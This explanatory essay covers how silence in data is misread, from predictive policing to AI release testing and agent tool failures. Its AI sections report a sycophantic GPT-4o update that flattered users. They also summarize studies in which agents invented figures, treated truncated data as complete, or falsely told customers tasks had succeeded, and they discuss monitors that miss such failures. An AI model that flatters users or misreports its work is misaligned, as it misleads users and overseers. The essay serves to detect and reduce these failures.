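*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the problem as an urn of colored balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its color shows whether the crime was recorded in district A or B. Every day the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same color.

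Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either district. Earlier patrols favored A, so the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B. Leaving luck aside, the next 1,000 days look like this:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Balls at the start | 60 | 40 |
| Visits | 600 | 400 |
| Crimes found | 60 | 40 |
| Balls at the end | 120 | 80 |

The police now have twice as many records, and 60% of the recorded crime is still in A. Luck can also create an imbalance where none existed. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, the long-run share of patrols in A is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%.

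If the districts differ even slightly, the urn eventually sends every patrol to one of them. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, police find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, and B ends up with all the patrols. But this can take a very long time. If the urn starts with 10 balls of each color, and we again ignore luck, B gets 56% of patrols after about 2,000 visits, 61% after 24,000 and 76% after 39 million. For two districts this similar, the imbalance that police inherit from old records matters far more than the gradual shift of patrols toward B.

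Patrols concentrated in one district faster in a simulation based on Oakland, where the estimated crime rates were further apart and 1% of the balls disappeared each day, just as old records lose influence in PredPol. The district with the most records started with 609 balls and the second with 379. Based on crime rates, the first district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 days.

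The researchers correct for this by discarding some of the crimes that patrols find. The more often police visit a district, the larger the share of its records the program drops. In the table's example, it would drop 60% of the 60 new records from A and 40% of the 40 from B, which leaves 24 from each and correctly suggests equal crime. Like the weights on film ratings, this adjusts for each record's propensity to exist, and it can't help where that propensity is zero, as in a district that officers never visit. In the simulations, the corrected urns moved toward the true crime rates.

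### Whether residents' reports break the loop

Police also learn about crime from people who call them, whether or not a patrol is nearby. This is a good objection to the simplest version of the urn model. When Ensign and colleagues give residents' reports and patrols' discoveries equal weight, their formula puts the first Oakland district's long-run share at about 60%, close to the correct 56.7% and far below 100%.

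However, that result assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime and patrols find it equally easily in both, but residents of B report half as much of it as residents of A. With the same equal weights, the model sends two-thirds of patrols to A. Police would get the same split from residents' reports alone. The patrols' own discoveries don't correct it, because the reports determine where patrols go. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may fail when reporting is skewed.

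*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a test by Akpinar and colleagues, who simulated crime in Bogotá. They left out patrols and used only crimes that victims had reported, with a different reporting rate for each district. Both of their prediction methods found fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of the actual crime rate. Using residents' reports can therefore weaken the feedback loop between patrols and crime data but still make a dangerous district look safe.

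There is less evidence from the field. A randomized trial compared days when a PredPol-type algorithm chose the hot spots with days when human analysts did, and found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial didn't examine where patrols would concentrate after long use. It also couldn't show whether the analysts, who worked from police records too, were biased in the same way.

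Some cities have stopped using the software. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020 after a decade, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland banned it in January 2021, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. But police who return to simpler methods of mapping past crimes keep the feedback loop. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore and found feedback in ordinary hot-spot policing as well as in PredPol. PredPol had the smaller racial gap in police presence in five of eight settings and was the most accurate in seven, though the researchers warn that it could become more biased than the simpler methods over a longer period. In some settings, the patrols drifted toward White neighborhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac had found in Oakland.

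In each setting, the Baltimore simulation gave every crime the same chance of entering the record through a resident's report, 40% in half of the settings and zero in the others. It therefore can't show what happens when some neighborhoods trust the police less and call them less often. To measure this gap, a city would need local surveys that ask people about crimes they never reported. The main US victimization survey gives national estimates, which Lum and Isaac found of little help in measuring the bias in one city's records.

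## AI releases and agents judged by the failures nobody logged

When AI developers judge a new model by test results and user feedback, their data has a gap like the one in police records, because failures that no test checks for and no user reports go unrecorded.

Even a log that catches every failure can't show that a model never fails. If a model fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives a simple rule for a clean record:

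95% upper bound on the failure rate = 3 / n

After 300 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. A model that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about one time in twenty. In spring 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had asked one question, a 1% failure rate would have meant 5 million failures a week. A developer would need three million clean tests to lower the bound to one in a million.

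The bound covers only failures that somebody would have logged. If the reporting rate is r, it becomes

3 / (n × r)

so if only a tenth of failures would reach the log, 300 clean tests allow a failure rate of 10%. If none would, the tests give no bound at all.

The formula also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose a quarter of real conversations are long ones about personal problems, but only 6 of the 300 tests are. Six clean tests can't rule out a 39% failure rate in those conversations, which would mean failures in about 10% of all conversations. Near-copies also raise the bound. If the 300 tests are 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the model passes or fails all ten wordings of a question together, they count as only 30 tests and the bound is again about 10%.

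Developers usually test several versions of a model and release the one that does best, so the optimizer's curse applies as well. Suppose a team runs 300 tests on each of twenty versions, all of which fail 1% of the time. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing every test, but if their results are independent, the chance that at least one does is over 60%. The team would then release that version, although it is no better than the others.

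### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model agreed with users too readily. It also flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

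The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

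Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as math, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, including those on behavior. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about its tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. Researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

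OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

This was partly a case of missing data. OpenAI had no score for sycophancy, and the A/B test could not easily supply one, because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 1 in 100 candid answers but only 1 in 200 flattering ones. A model that flatters more will then get fewer complaints, and a developer who treats few complaints as a sign of high quality will choose it. Similarly, an abusive post draws few complaints when a recommender shows it to a receptive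 audience.

But the testers did give a warning, and OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed it. The release therefore had more to do with overruling that warning than with treating missing data as a sign of safety. The missing test still mattered, because without it the testers had only a vague feeling to set against several favorable measurements. It is hard to judge from outside how much it mattered, since both accounts come from the company and neither includes the test scores or the size of the user trial. The problem became clear within three days of the release, which suggests that a test designed to look for it would have had a good chance of finding it.

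OpenAI promised changes that address both problems. To fill the gap in its data, it said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, improve its other tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment on it. To give warnings more weight, it committed to blocking a release over issues such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also said it would publish known limitations with small updates as well as large ones.

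### When a tool returns nothing

In the GPT-4o case, people judged a model. AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks, have to make similar judgments about the data they receive. Many of their tools are APIs, which let one program request data from another. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) defines a silent failure as a tool call that appears to succeed but returns incomplete or otherwise inadequate information without properly warning the agent or user.

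*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a commercial people-search service. A search for staff with the rank "vp" at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 people. When the researchers wrote "vice_president" instead, the service returned no one and reported success. When they entered the company size in the wrong format, it ignored the size limit and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no limit.

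The researchers then gave twelve models ordinary requests that required live services of this kind. In 94 runs, the service's last response contained no records, usually because the model had used a reasonable word that the service didn't recognize. In 41% of these runs, the model told the user there were no matches, in most cases without expressing doubt. In another 12%, it invented a figure, such as one model's answer that 5 to 7 million engineers worked at US companies. The models did not say there were no matches in comparison runs where the service returned records, so the empty results caused the error.

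Comparing probabilities would have helped. Suppose one search in ten uses a word the service doesn't support, and only one correctly worded search in a thousand has no matches. Then about 99% of empty results come from the wording. An empty result for something as common as engineers is much better evidence that the search failed than that the country has no engineers.

The models tried another word in only 11 of the 94 runs, and never found any records that way. They tried synonyms such as "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service accepted none of them. One model dropped the filter and got 42.6 million records, which would have been another wrong answer if it had reported them as matches.

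### When a tool returns only part of the data

Incomplete results can mislead an agent more than empty ones. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) on 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests. They introduced nine kinds of fault and compared each final answer with the correct one. In one run, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total for all rows, in effect counting the missing sales as zero. The correct total was $48,750.

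The agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3% of the 2,100 runs with faults. The rate was 38.3% when the fault cut data short. In some of these runs the fault changed nothing, for instance because there was only one row to return, so the rate when data was actually lost was probably higher.

To separate the effect of the content from that of the fault, Kaynar and colleagues interrupted the same tool calls and changed only what came back:

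| What the tool returned | Correct answer | False answer | Reported the problem or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| An empty but valid result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The agents could still reach the correct answer by another route, such as a second file, but they had to notice that they needed one. In 91% of the runs where the faulty call returned incomplete or malformed data, they repeated the call at most once.

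Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper difference between announced and silent failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made every tool call fail. Their main analysis covers 688 requests. When the tool reported an error, the model never gave a false value or a false excuse for not answering. When the tool reported success but returned nothing usable, the model gave one or the other 45.3% of the time if the word "REDACTED" replaced the value, 8.1% if the result was empty and 3.5% if the response broke off before the value.

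Truncated data was therefore the least harmful kind of silent failure in this experiment and the most harmful in Kaynar and colleagues' study, probably because a balance cut off before the number is visibly missing, while a sales table cut in half can still look complete. Similar reasoning may explain why empty results caused fewer errors here than in the searches for people. "None" can answer a question about how many engineers there are, but not a request for an account balance.

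Pressure to answer may also affect whether agents report failures. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested what six models reported after a tool had failed, and 22.8% of responses claimed success. For the three models tested first, the rate was 85.0% when the prompt forced a choice between answers and near zero when the prompt was neutral. The prompts came with different tasks, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

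### Reports that a task succeeded

An agent can also report that it has changed something when it hasn't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analyzed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations involving eight families of models. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations and claimed success in 616 of those. In some, the agent told a customer that a refund had gone through, but the database contained no refund. A company that counted only the failures its agents reported would miss all 616, though some may have had nothing to do with a silent tool.

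False claims of success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the change had happened. This suggests that an independent check helps, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and Advani cautions that more settings of this kind are needed to establish the cause.

Having another AI model read the transcript was a poor substitute for checking the database. Given one false success and one real one, the best AI judge identified the false one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work. A simple program trained on word frequencies scored 83% on tasks outside its training data.

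### What reduces the error

One remedy is to make the tool report its failures. In Li and colleagues' study, the instructions for one search field gave a single example of an accepted value, and the models chose an unrecognized value in all 88 attempts. After the researchers listed every accepted value in a form that software could check, the models chose an unrecognized value in none of 89 attempts.

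The researchers also sent deliberately faulty requests to services from 27 vendors. All 111 requests that broke a rule software could check produced an error message, but 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in a written description failed silently. The gateway the researchers used to reach the services generated 110 of the 111 error messages, and they are affiliated with the company behind it. The result therefore shows what automatic checking can do, but little about how carefully the vendors themselves check requests.

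Another remedy is to give the model an explicit way to report a failure. Sethi and colleagues required the model to write either "OK" or "FAILED" on a status line before each answer. This cut false values and false excuses from 14.10% of responses to 0.87%. Telling the model to verify the result, without offering an alternative to answering, reduced the share only to 6.54%. Every tool call in the experiment failed, so these figures don't show how often the status line would lead a model to reject a good result.

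Even a clear warning may not be enough. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, asked models how many of 400 catalog records met two or three conditions. They made the catalog return wrong counts, for example by ignoring a condition. Their system, SilentGuard, detects this by sending extra queries. For any two conditions A and B,

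count(A and B) + count(A and not B) = count(A)

Suppose 120 records are red and 30 of them are also large. A catalog that ignores size returns 120 for "red and large" and 120 for "red and not large". The two counts should add up to 120, but they add up to 240, so at least one must be wrong. The researchers compared several ways of acting on this check. The table shows how often seven open models and three OpenAI models then gave a wrong count.

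| Response to a failed check | Seven open models (average) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warn the model | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Withhold the count | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Most of the models received evidence that the count was wrong but reported the count anyway. Withholding the count worked because it took the decision away from them. Like pessimism in reinforcement learning, this has a drawback, since SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. Dip and colleagues calculated the effect for the open models if a quarter of tasks involved a silent fault. Out of 100 tasks, an unguarded agent would answer about 68 correctly and 22 wrongly. With SilentGuard, it would answer about 65 correctly and 2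 wrongly, and leave 33 unanswered. In most settings, it is worthwhile to give up about three correct answers to avoid twenty wrong ones.

SilentGuard did less well on six new kinds of fault, where it cut wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5% but also halved the number of correct ones. Some of these faults left the counts consistent with each other, so the check missed them. For example, if a catalog misreads "red" the same way in every query, the sums still match.

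### A quiet monitor as evidence

Many developers use a monitor, often a second AI model, to watch an agent and step in when something looks wrong. Kaynar and colleagues tested a monitor that began reviewing the agent's steps after an error appeared, and also checked the final answer against what the tools had returned. It reduced the rate of false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when the data was truncated. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data. A truncated table produces no error message, and a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received.

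The strength of the evidence from a monitor that raises no alarms therefore depends on its catch rate, which replaces the reporting rate in the formula for zero failures. If a monitor catches half of all failures and raises no alarm in 3,000 independent runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 / (3,000 × 0.5) = 0.2%. If it catches only one failure in twenty, the bound is 2%. The catch rate also has to apply to the kind of failure in question, since a monitor that is good at spotting error messages may miss nearly all truncated data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its cheating monitor on cases of cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how many it missed, and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

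Some monitors also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that the chain of thought will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. If that happens, a lack of warning signs there will be weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

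## How to detect that an optimizer is misreading silence

Besides measuring a monitor's catch rate, reviewers can test how an optimizer treats missing data. The easiest checks use records that the system already keeps. Later ones involve changing the optimizer's inputs, planting faults or sending people to check in person.

### Recording where each value came from

SiliconANGLE (2020) reported that a false usage reading of zero caused a Google outage in December 2020, which lasted about an hour and was noticed by millions of people. Google was moving its User ID Service, part of its authentication system, to a new program for allotting computing resources. Parts of the old program stayed in place and wrongly reported that the service was using nothing. When a grace period ran out, automated systems cut the service's allotment. SecurityWeek quotes Google's explanation that its safety checks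 prevented many unintended changes but didn't cover a reported load of zero.

A reviewer should first check whether the system records how it obtained each value. It needs at least three labels: measured, filled in, and truly zero. If a complaint line received no calls, its count is a true zero only if the line was working. If the line was disconnected, the count is missing.

A count of 0 errors helps show that a program is running only if the program itself reported the 0. Prometheus' *Instrumentation*, a guide to a common monitoring program, advises programmers to have their software report 0 from the start for any count they know will exist, such as errors. A healthy program then reports 0 errors, while a crashed one reports nothing. Grafana, which makes another monitoring tool, describes how to add the 0 later, whenever a query returns nothing. It recommends this only where missing data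 isn't a problem, because a crashed program would also show 0 errors.

*DAAF* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of confusing missing data with zeros. Part of the system it describes estimates whether an AI customer-service agent has failed at a task, using signs of trouble in the agent's actions, user feedback, and disagreement between repeated runs. Some of these signals are often unavailable. Each signal runs from 0 to 1, with higher values pointing to failure. A user who says the problem is solved scores 0, so replacing missing feedback with zero treats silence as a report of success.

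The table shows how often the system gave the failed task a higher failure score than the successful one in randomly chosen pairs. Guessing would score 50%.

| Treatment of missing signals | 114 test tasks | 50 development tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as unavailable | 56.1% | 73.9% |
| Filled with the signal's average | 56.1% | 73.9% |
| Filled with zero | 44.6% | 48.0% |

When gaps were filled with zeros, the system did worse than guessing on both the development and test tasks. Even the better treatments barely beat guessing on the test tasks, and the researchers had used the development tasks to tune the system, so 73.9% probably overstates how well the system works. Filling gaps with the average worked exactly as well as marking them. The experiment is therefore evidence against using zeros, but it doesn't show that labeling gaps works better than filling them with a neutral value.

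Labels did help Hanad and colleagues to predict security ratings, cutting the average error from 1.46 points to 0.78 on a 100-point scale.

Overall verdicts also need labels that show what was tested. In *SABLE* (Li and Kim, 2026), language models adjusted electronic circuits until simulations showed that the circuits met a specification. When the researchers switched off the measurements for one part of the specification, a model passed after two rounds instead of three, because nothing tested that part. Li and Kim now record which measurements each pass is based on. They ran this comparison only once, with one model, but it shows how removing a test can look like an improvement.

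Labels won't show when accurate measurements are unrepresentative. The commuter's tenth route had 950 real measurements of 18 minutes, and all of them would be labeled "measured", but the drivers who met the blockage reported nothing.

### Comparing choices with data

Once values have labels, a reviewer can check whether the optimizer favors options without data. If 5% of options lack data but get 40% of choices, the optimizer picks them at 8 times their share (40 / 5). It picks measured options at 0.63 times theirs (60 / 95), so the average unmeasured option gets almost 13 times as many choices as the average measured one.

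One test compares how often an optimizer picks unmeasured options with how common those options are. It should count only the options available for each choice, since a driver in the north of a city can't use a road in the south. It should also separate ordinary conditions from emergencies. A route planner might pick unmeasured roads in proportion to their number on ordinary days but eight times as often on the day of a fire, and a yearly average would hide the difference.

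A high ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the fallback value is too favorable. New servers may be faster than old ones, or a recommender may be trying unfamiliar films on purpose. Random error can also raise the ratio. In the earlier example of ten equally good routes, the planner picked the one badly measured route 44% of the time, or 4.4 times its share, even though the planner's estimates were right on average. A ratio near zero suggests that the optimizer is avoiding options because they lack data.

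The reviewer can narrow down the cause by comparing predicted and actual results separately for measured and unmeasured options. If trips on measured roads take one minute longer than predicted and trips on unmeasured roads take nine minutes longer, the fallback value is probably too low. This works only if the bad trips get recorded.

### Hiding the data on bad options

A masking test shows how a system responds to missing data. The reviewer copies the system, deletes the copy's data on options known to be bad, and checks whether the copy picks them more often. For example, a route planner might send 1% of test trips down a group of roads that take 50 minutes. If that share rises to 30% when the travel times for those roads are hidden, drivers would be worse off whenever that data went missing.

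Some increase is normal, because even a neutral fallback value makes a hidden bad road look average. The reviewer should therefore also check the new scores. If roads with missing data take 30 minutes on average, their scores should be about 30, and a score of 18 is too favorable.

Hanad and colleagues ran a similar test on their model of security ratings, where a higher score means better security. They hid some of the 40 checks, starting with those that applied to the fewest organizations:

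| Checks kept | Average change in predicted rating | Ratings that moved by more than 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | −0.1 | 2.3% |
| 18 | +4.5 | 69.4% |
| 14 | +8.1 | 83.5% |
| 10 | +20.2 | 97.4% |

The organizations looked safer when the model had less data about them, even though their security hadn't changed. The first 22 checks didn't reveal this.

The model had labels showing which checks applied. But the researchers marked each hidden check as not applicable, so an irrelevant check and one with a missing result had the same label. They also chose which checks to hide by how widely each check applied, not by whether an organization had failed it. Hiding only failed checks would test more directly whether missing data conceals danger.

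Artificial gaps may be easier to handle than real ones. If a reviewer hides one road's travel times, the planner may estimate them well from neighboring roads, but a wildfire can cut off data from all of those roads at once.

### Planting known failures

The tests so far examine how the optimizer uses its data. To find out how many failures reach the data in the first place, a reviewer can plant some and count how many the log catches. If the log catches 6 of 20 planted failures, the reporting rate is 30%. If it also contains 12 real failures, then

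estimated real failures = 12 / (6/20) = 40

This figure is rough because only 20 failures were planted. A 95% confidence interval for the reporting rate runs from about 12% to 54%, which puts the number of real failures anywhere from 22 to about 100. If the log had recorded 60 of 200 planted failures, the range for real failures would be roughly 33 to 50. Neither range accounts for chance variation in the count of 12 real failures.

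The calculation assumes that planted and real failures are equally likely to be logged. If planted ones are twice as likely to be logged, the reporting rate for real failures is 15%, and there were about 80 of them. Staff who know about the test may also watch more closely than usual.

It helps to plant several kinds of failure and count each separately. Suppose ten of the planted failures were crashes and ten were wrong answers with no error message, and the log recorded six of the crashes and none of the wrong answers. If all 12 real failures in the log are crashes, there were probably about 20 real crashes. The number of real wrong answers can't be estimated from the log, so the estimate of 40 total failures that comes from pooling the two kinds is meaningless.

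Li and Kim planted fake secrets to test a filter that keeps confidential chip data from reaching a language model in the cloud. They knew the exact text of each fake, so they could recognize a leak even if the filter's search patterns missed it. No protected text got through in eight fixed attacks, two readings of real circuits and ten sessions with an AI attacker. By the 3/n rule, the leak rate could still be as high as 15% after 20 clean trials, even if those trials are typical of real use.

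Where several people can report the same fault, as with New York's street trees, analysts can estimate the reporting rate from repeat reports without planting test faults.

### Inspecting silent cases at random

A random sample of silent cases can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant, because inspectors look at whatever is there. The sample size limits what they can rule out. If a city has 10,000 streets with no complaints and inspectors find nothing wrong on a random 60 of them, up to 5% of the streets, or 500, could still be dangerous. If they check 300 and find nothing wrong, that limit falls to 100 streets.

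When inspectors do find problems, the sample can show whether silence is evidence of safety. Suppose the city also has 2,000 streets with complaints, of which 600 are dangerous. Inspectors visit 100 of the 10,000 silent streets and find 4 dangerous ones, which suggests about 400 in all. The two probabilities in the odds formula are then

P(silence | dangerous) = 400 / 1,000 = 0.40

P(silence | safe) = 9,600 / 11,000 = 0.87

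The likelihood ratio for silence is 0.46, so in this city a lack of complaints is a good sign, roughly halving the odds of danger. But 40% of the dangerous streets are silent, and a repair department that waits for complaints will never reach them. With a sample of 100, the number of dangerous silent streets could be from about 110 to 990.

Inspectors have to choose the streets at random, because a sample of streets that are easy to reach would have its own selection effect. They can visit some kinds of street more often than others if they record each street's chance of being chosen and weight the results accordingly, as with the film ratings.

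When checking an optimizer, it is often better to sample the choices it made than the options it had. Suppose a route planner covers 10,000 streets with no data, and 100 of them carry half of the trips it sends down such streets. A random sample of 100 streets from the 10,000 will include only about one of the busy ones, but about half of the trips in a random sample of those trips will be on them.

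Random inspection is poor at finding very rare hazards, which would take tens of thousands of visits to rule out. It also misses hazards that inspectors overlook or that have gone by the time they arrive.

### Heartbeats and alarms on absent data

A data feed can stop between inspections. A heartbeat is a regular test signal whose absence shows that something has broken. Prometheus' guide describes one for systems that process items in stages. Dummy items, each stamped with its entry time, pass through the whole system, and each stage reports the latest stamp it has seen. If the latest stamp is one minute old at the second stage and 40 minutes old at the third, items are getting stuck between them.

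A heartbeat signal helps only if someone has set an alert for when it stops. The monitoring tool Prometheus fires an alert only when the alert's query returns a result. Robust Perception, a Prometheus consultancy, gives the example of an alert that fires when fewer than half of a service's servers are up. If six of ten servers stop responding, the share is 40% and the alert fires. If all ten drop off Prometheus's list of servers, there is no share to calculate, so the alert doesn't fire. If only the six broken servers drop off the list, the share among the remaining four is 100%, so the alert doesn't fire either.

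The remedy is a separate alert that uses the `absent` function, which returns 1 when no matching data exists, according to Prometheus' *Query functions*. Robust Perception notes that each service needs its own such alert because Prometheus can't determine which data should exist.

Grafana suggests a query that finds any source that reported in the past 24 hours but not in the past 10 minutes. This catches a single missing server without a separate rule for each one. But after a server has been silent for a day, it no longer matches the query, and the alert ends even though the server hasn't recovered. Checking against an independent list of the sources that should be reporting avoids this. Detecting road closures similarly depends on knowing how many phones to expect.

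Amazon's monitoring service, CloudWatch, lets users choose how an alarm treats gaps in its data. AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* describes four settings. The table shows the result of each for an alarm that normally needs three bad readings in a row and looks back over the last five.

| Last five readings | Mark as missing (default) | Keep current state | Treat as bad | Treat as good |
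|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good, then four missing | OK | OK | OK | OK |
| All missing | Insufficient data | Unchanged | Alarm | OK |
| Two missing, one bad, two missing | Alarm | Unchanged | Alarm | OK |

Under the last setting, a server can send one bad reading, stop reporting and still have a status of OK. Alarms on DynamoDB, an Amazon database, keep their current state by default, so an alarm that was OK when the data stopped will stay OK. The general default is safer because it has a separate state for insufficient data, but that state won't alert anyone if the only notification is tied to the alarm state.

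No single way to treat missing data is right for every signal. AWS suggests treating gaps as a sign of trouble when a healthy system reports constantly, and as a sign of health when the signal appears only after an error.

Alarms that track many sources at once can override the user's setting for missing data. If one source disappears from such an alarm in CloudWatch, its status changes to OK regardless of that setting. Grafana does something similar if an alert is firing because one region's servers are slow and that region then stops reporting. After two more checks, Grafana returns the alert to normal and sends a notice that the problem is resolved. It attaches a note that the data went missing, but recipients may not see the note unless they have chosen to display it. The tools work this way because cloud servers are added and removed with demand, and an alert for each removal would cause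 too many false alarms.

A working heartbeat shows that test signals get through, but reports of real failures still might not. Pressing the test button on a smoke alarm shows that the battery and siren work, but not that smoke from a basement fire would reach it.

### What the recorded data can't settle

All of these checks use information from outside the ordinary record. Statistical tests on the record alone generally can't show that data are missing at random. *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) explains that testing a model of why data are missing would require the missing data.

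*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) says that Rubin's version of the missing-at-random assumption is untestable, but that a stricter version can be tested if at least two variables have gaps. Suppose a city's road sensors record speeds and vehicle counts, and both are sometimes missing. If speeds go missing more often where the recorded counts are low, even among roads of the same type, the stricter assumption is false. Finding no such pattern doesn't confirm the assumption, since speeds could still be going missing because they are low.

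*On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) shows that some models in which data are missing not at random (MNAR) have testable consequences. Each test checks only one model, and passing it doesn't rule out every other explanation for the missing data.

A follow-up sample that recovers some of the missing values allows a direct test. *An integrated approach to test for missing not at random* (2022) analyzes one such test, which adds the recovered values to the data and checks whether the values help predict which ones were originally missing. Randomly inspecting streets with no data provides the same kind of information.

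### Worst-case bounds and sensitivity analysis

When nobody can recover the missing values, it is still possible to calculate the best and worst they could be. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, and the resulting ranges are often called Manski bounds. For the share of cases that are bad,

lower bound = recorded bad cases / all cases

upper bound = (recorded bad cases + missing cases) / all cases

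Imagine a delivery company choosing between two road networks after a storm. Every coastal road has a working sensor, and 20% of the roads are blocked. Only 60 of the 100 inland roads have a working sensor, and 6 of those 60 are blocked. If the other 40 are all open, 6% of inland roads are blocked. If they are all blocked, the figure is 46%. Because this range includes the coastal figure of 20%, the company can't tell from the data which network is better. A planner that ignored the 40 silent roads would estimate that 10% of inland roads are blocked and choose inland.

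The bounds are narrower when less data is missing. If 90 inland roads reported and 5 were blocked, the blocked share would be between 5% and 15%, and inland would be the better choice even if all 10 silent roads were blocked. Haas and colleagues' test for missing database statistics is based on the same reasoning.

Someone has to specify the worst plausible value for a quantity with no natural maximum, such as a delay. The bounds are also often too wide to be useful, since it is rarely plausible that every road with missing data is blocked.

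Sensitivity analysis covers the ground between the extremes. In the original inland example, 10% of the reporting roads were blocked. If silent roads are k times as likely to be blocked, the overall share is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 10% × k = 6% + 4% × k

The total is 10% at k = 1 and 14% at k = 2, and it reaches the coastal figure of 20% at k = 3.5. The company can then ask whether silent roads could be more than 3.5 times as likely to be blocked as the others. That could easily be true if the storm also cut power to the sensors, but it is much less likely if a contractor had switched them off for maintenance a week earlier.

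Inspecting a few silent roads can help answer this. Suppose the inland network is much larger but has the same percentages, and drivers check 20 randomly chosen silent roads and find 2 blocked. The best estimate of k is then 1, with a 95% confidence interval that extends up to about 3.2, just below the tipping point. Those 20 checks help the decision more than any amount of further data from the roads that already report.

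### Choosing a fallback value

Random inspections can estimate the neutral fallback value, the average for options with missing data. How much risk to take with an unmeasured option is a separate question, and the answer depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose an unmeasured shortcut saves 5 minutes if it is open and costs 60 if it is blocked. Taking it is worthwhile on average only if the probability of a blockage, p, satisfies

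60p < 5(1 − p)

which means p must be below 5/65, or about 7.7%. If a blocked road could mean driving into a fire, minutes are the wrong measure, and a rule should exclude the road altogether, as Waze's evacuation zones do.

It is better to keep such rules separate from the estimate. If programmers build the caution in by assigning 60 minutes to every unmeasured road, those roads look just as bad on a calm day as during a fire. Reviewers also can't tell whether the 60 came from evidence or caution.

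Some systems can decline to decide. Yuan and colleagues' system returns "unresolved" when a failure seems likely but no available repair has enough support, and a human can then take over. However, cautious systems may decline very often. Hanad and colleagues tried to accept only ratings that would stay within 2 points if only 18 checks were visible. To keep unstable ratings below 15% of those accepted, they could accept only 16% of cases. With a limit of 30%, they could accept 89%.

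The system also needs a way to measure new options. Where mistakes would do little harm, it can use a small share of its choices to try these options. A delivery company with 1,000 trips a day could send 1% of them along unmeasured roads in ordinary weather. With 50 such roads, each would get one trip every five days and take 150 days to reach 30 trips. The company might instead begin with the ten most promising roads, which would each reach 30 trips in 30 days. Where mistakes would be dangerous, it should send an inspector or use a remote camera instead.

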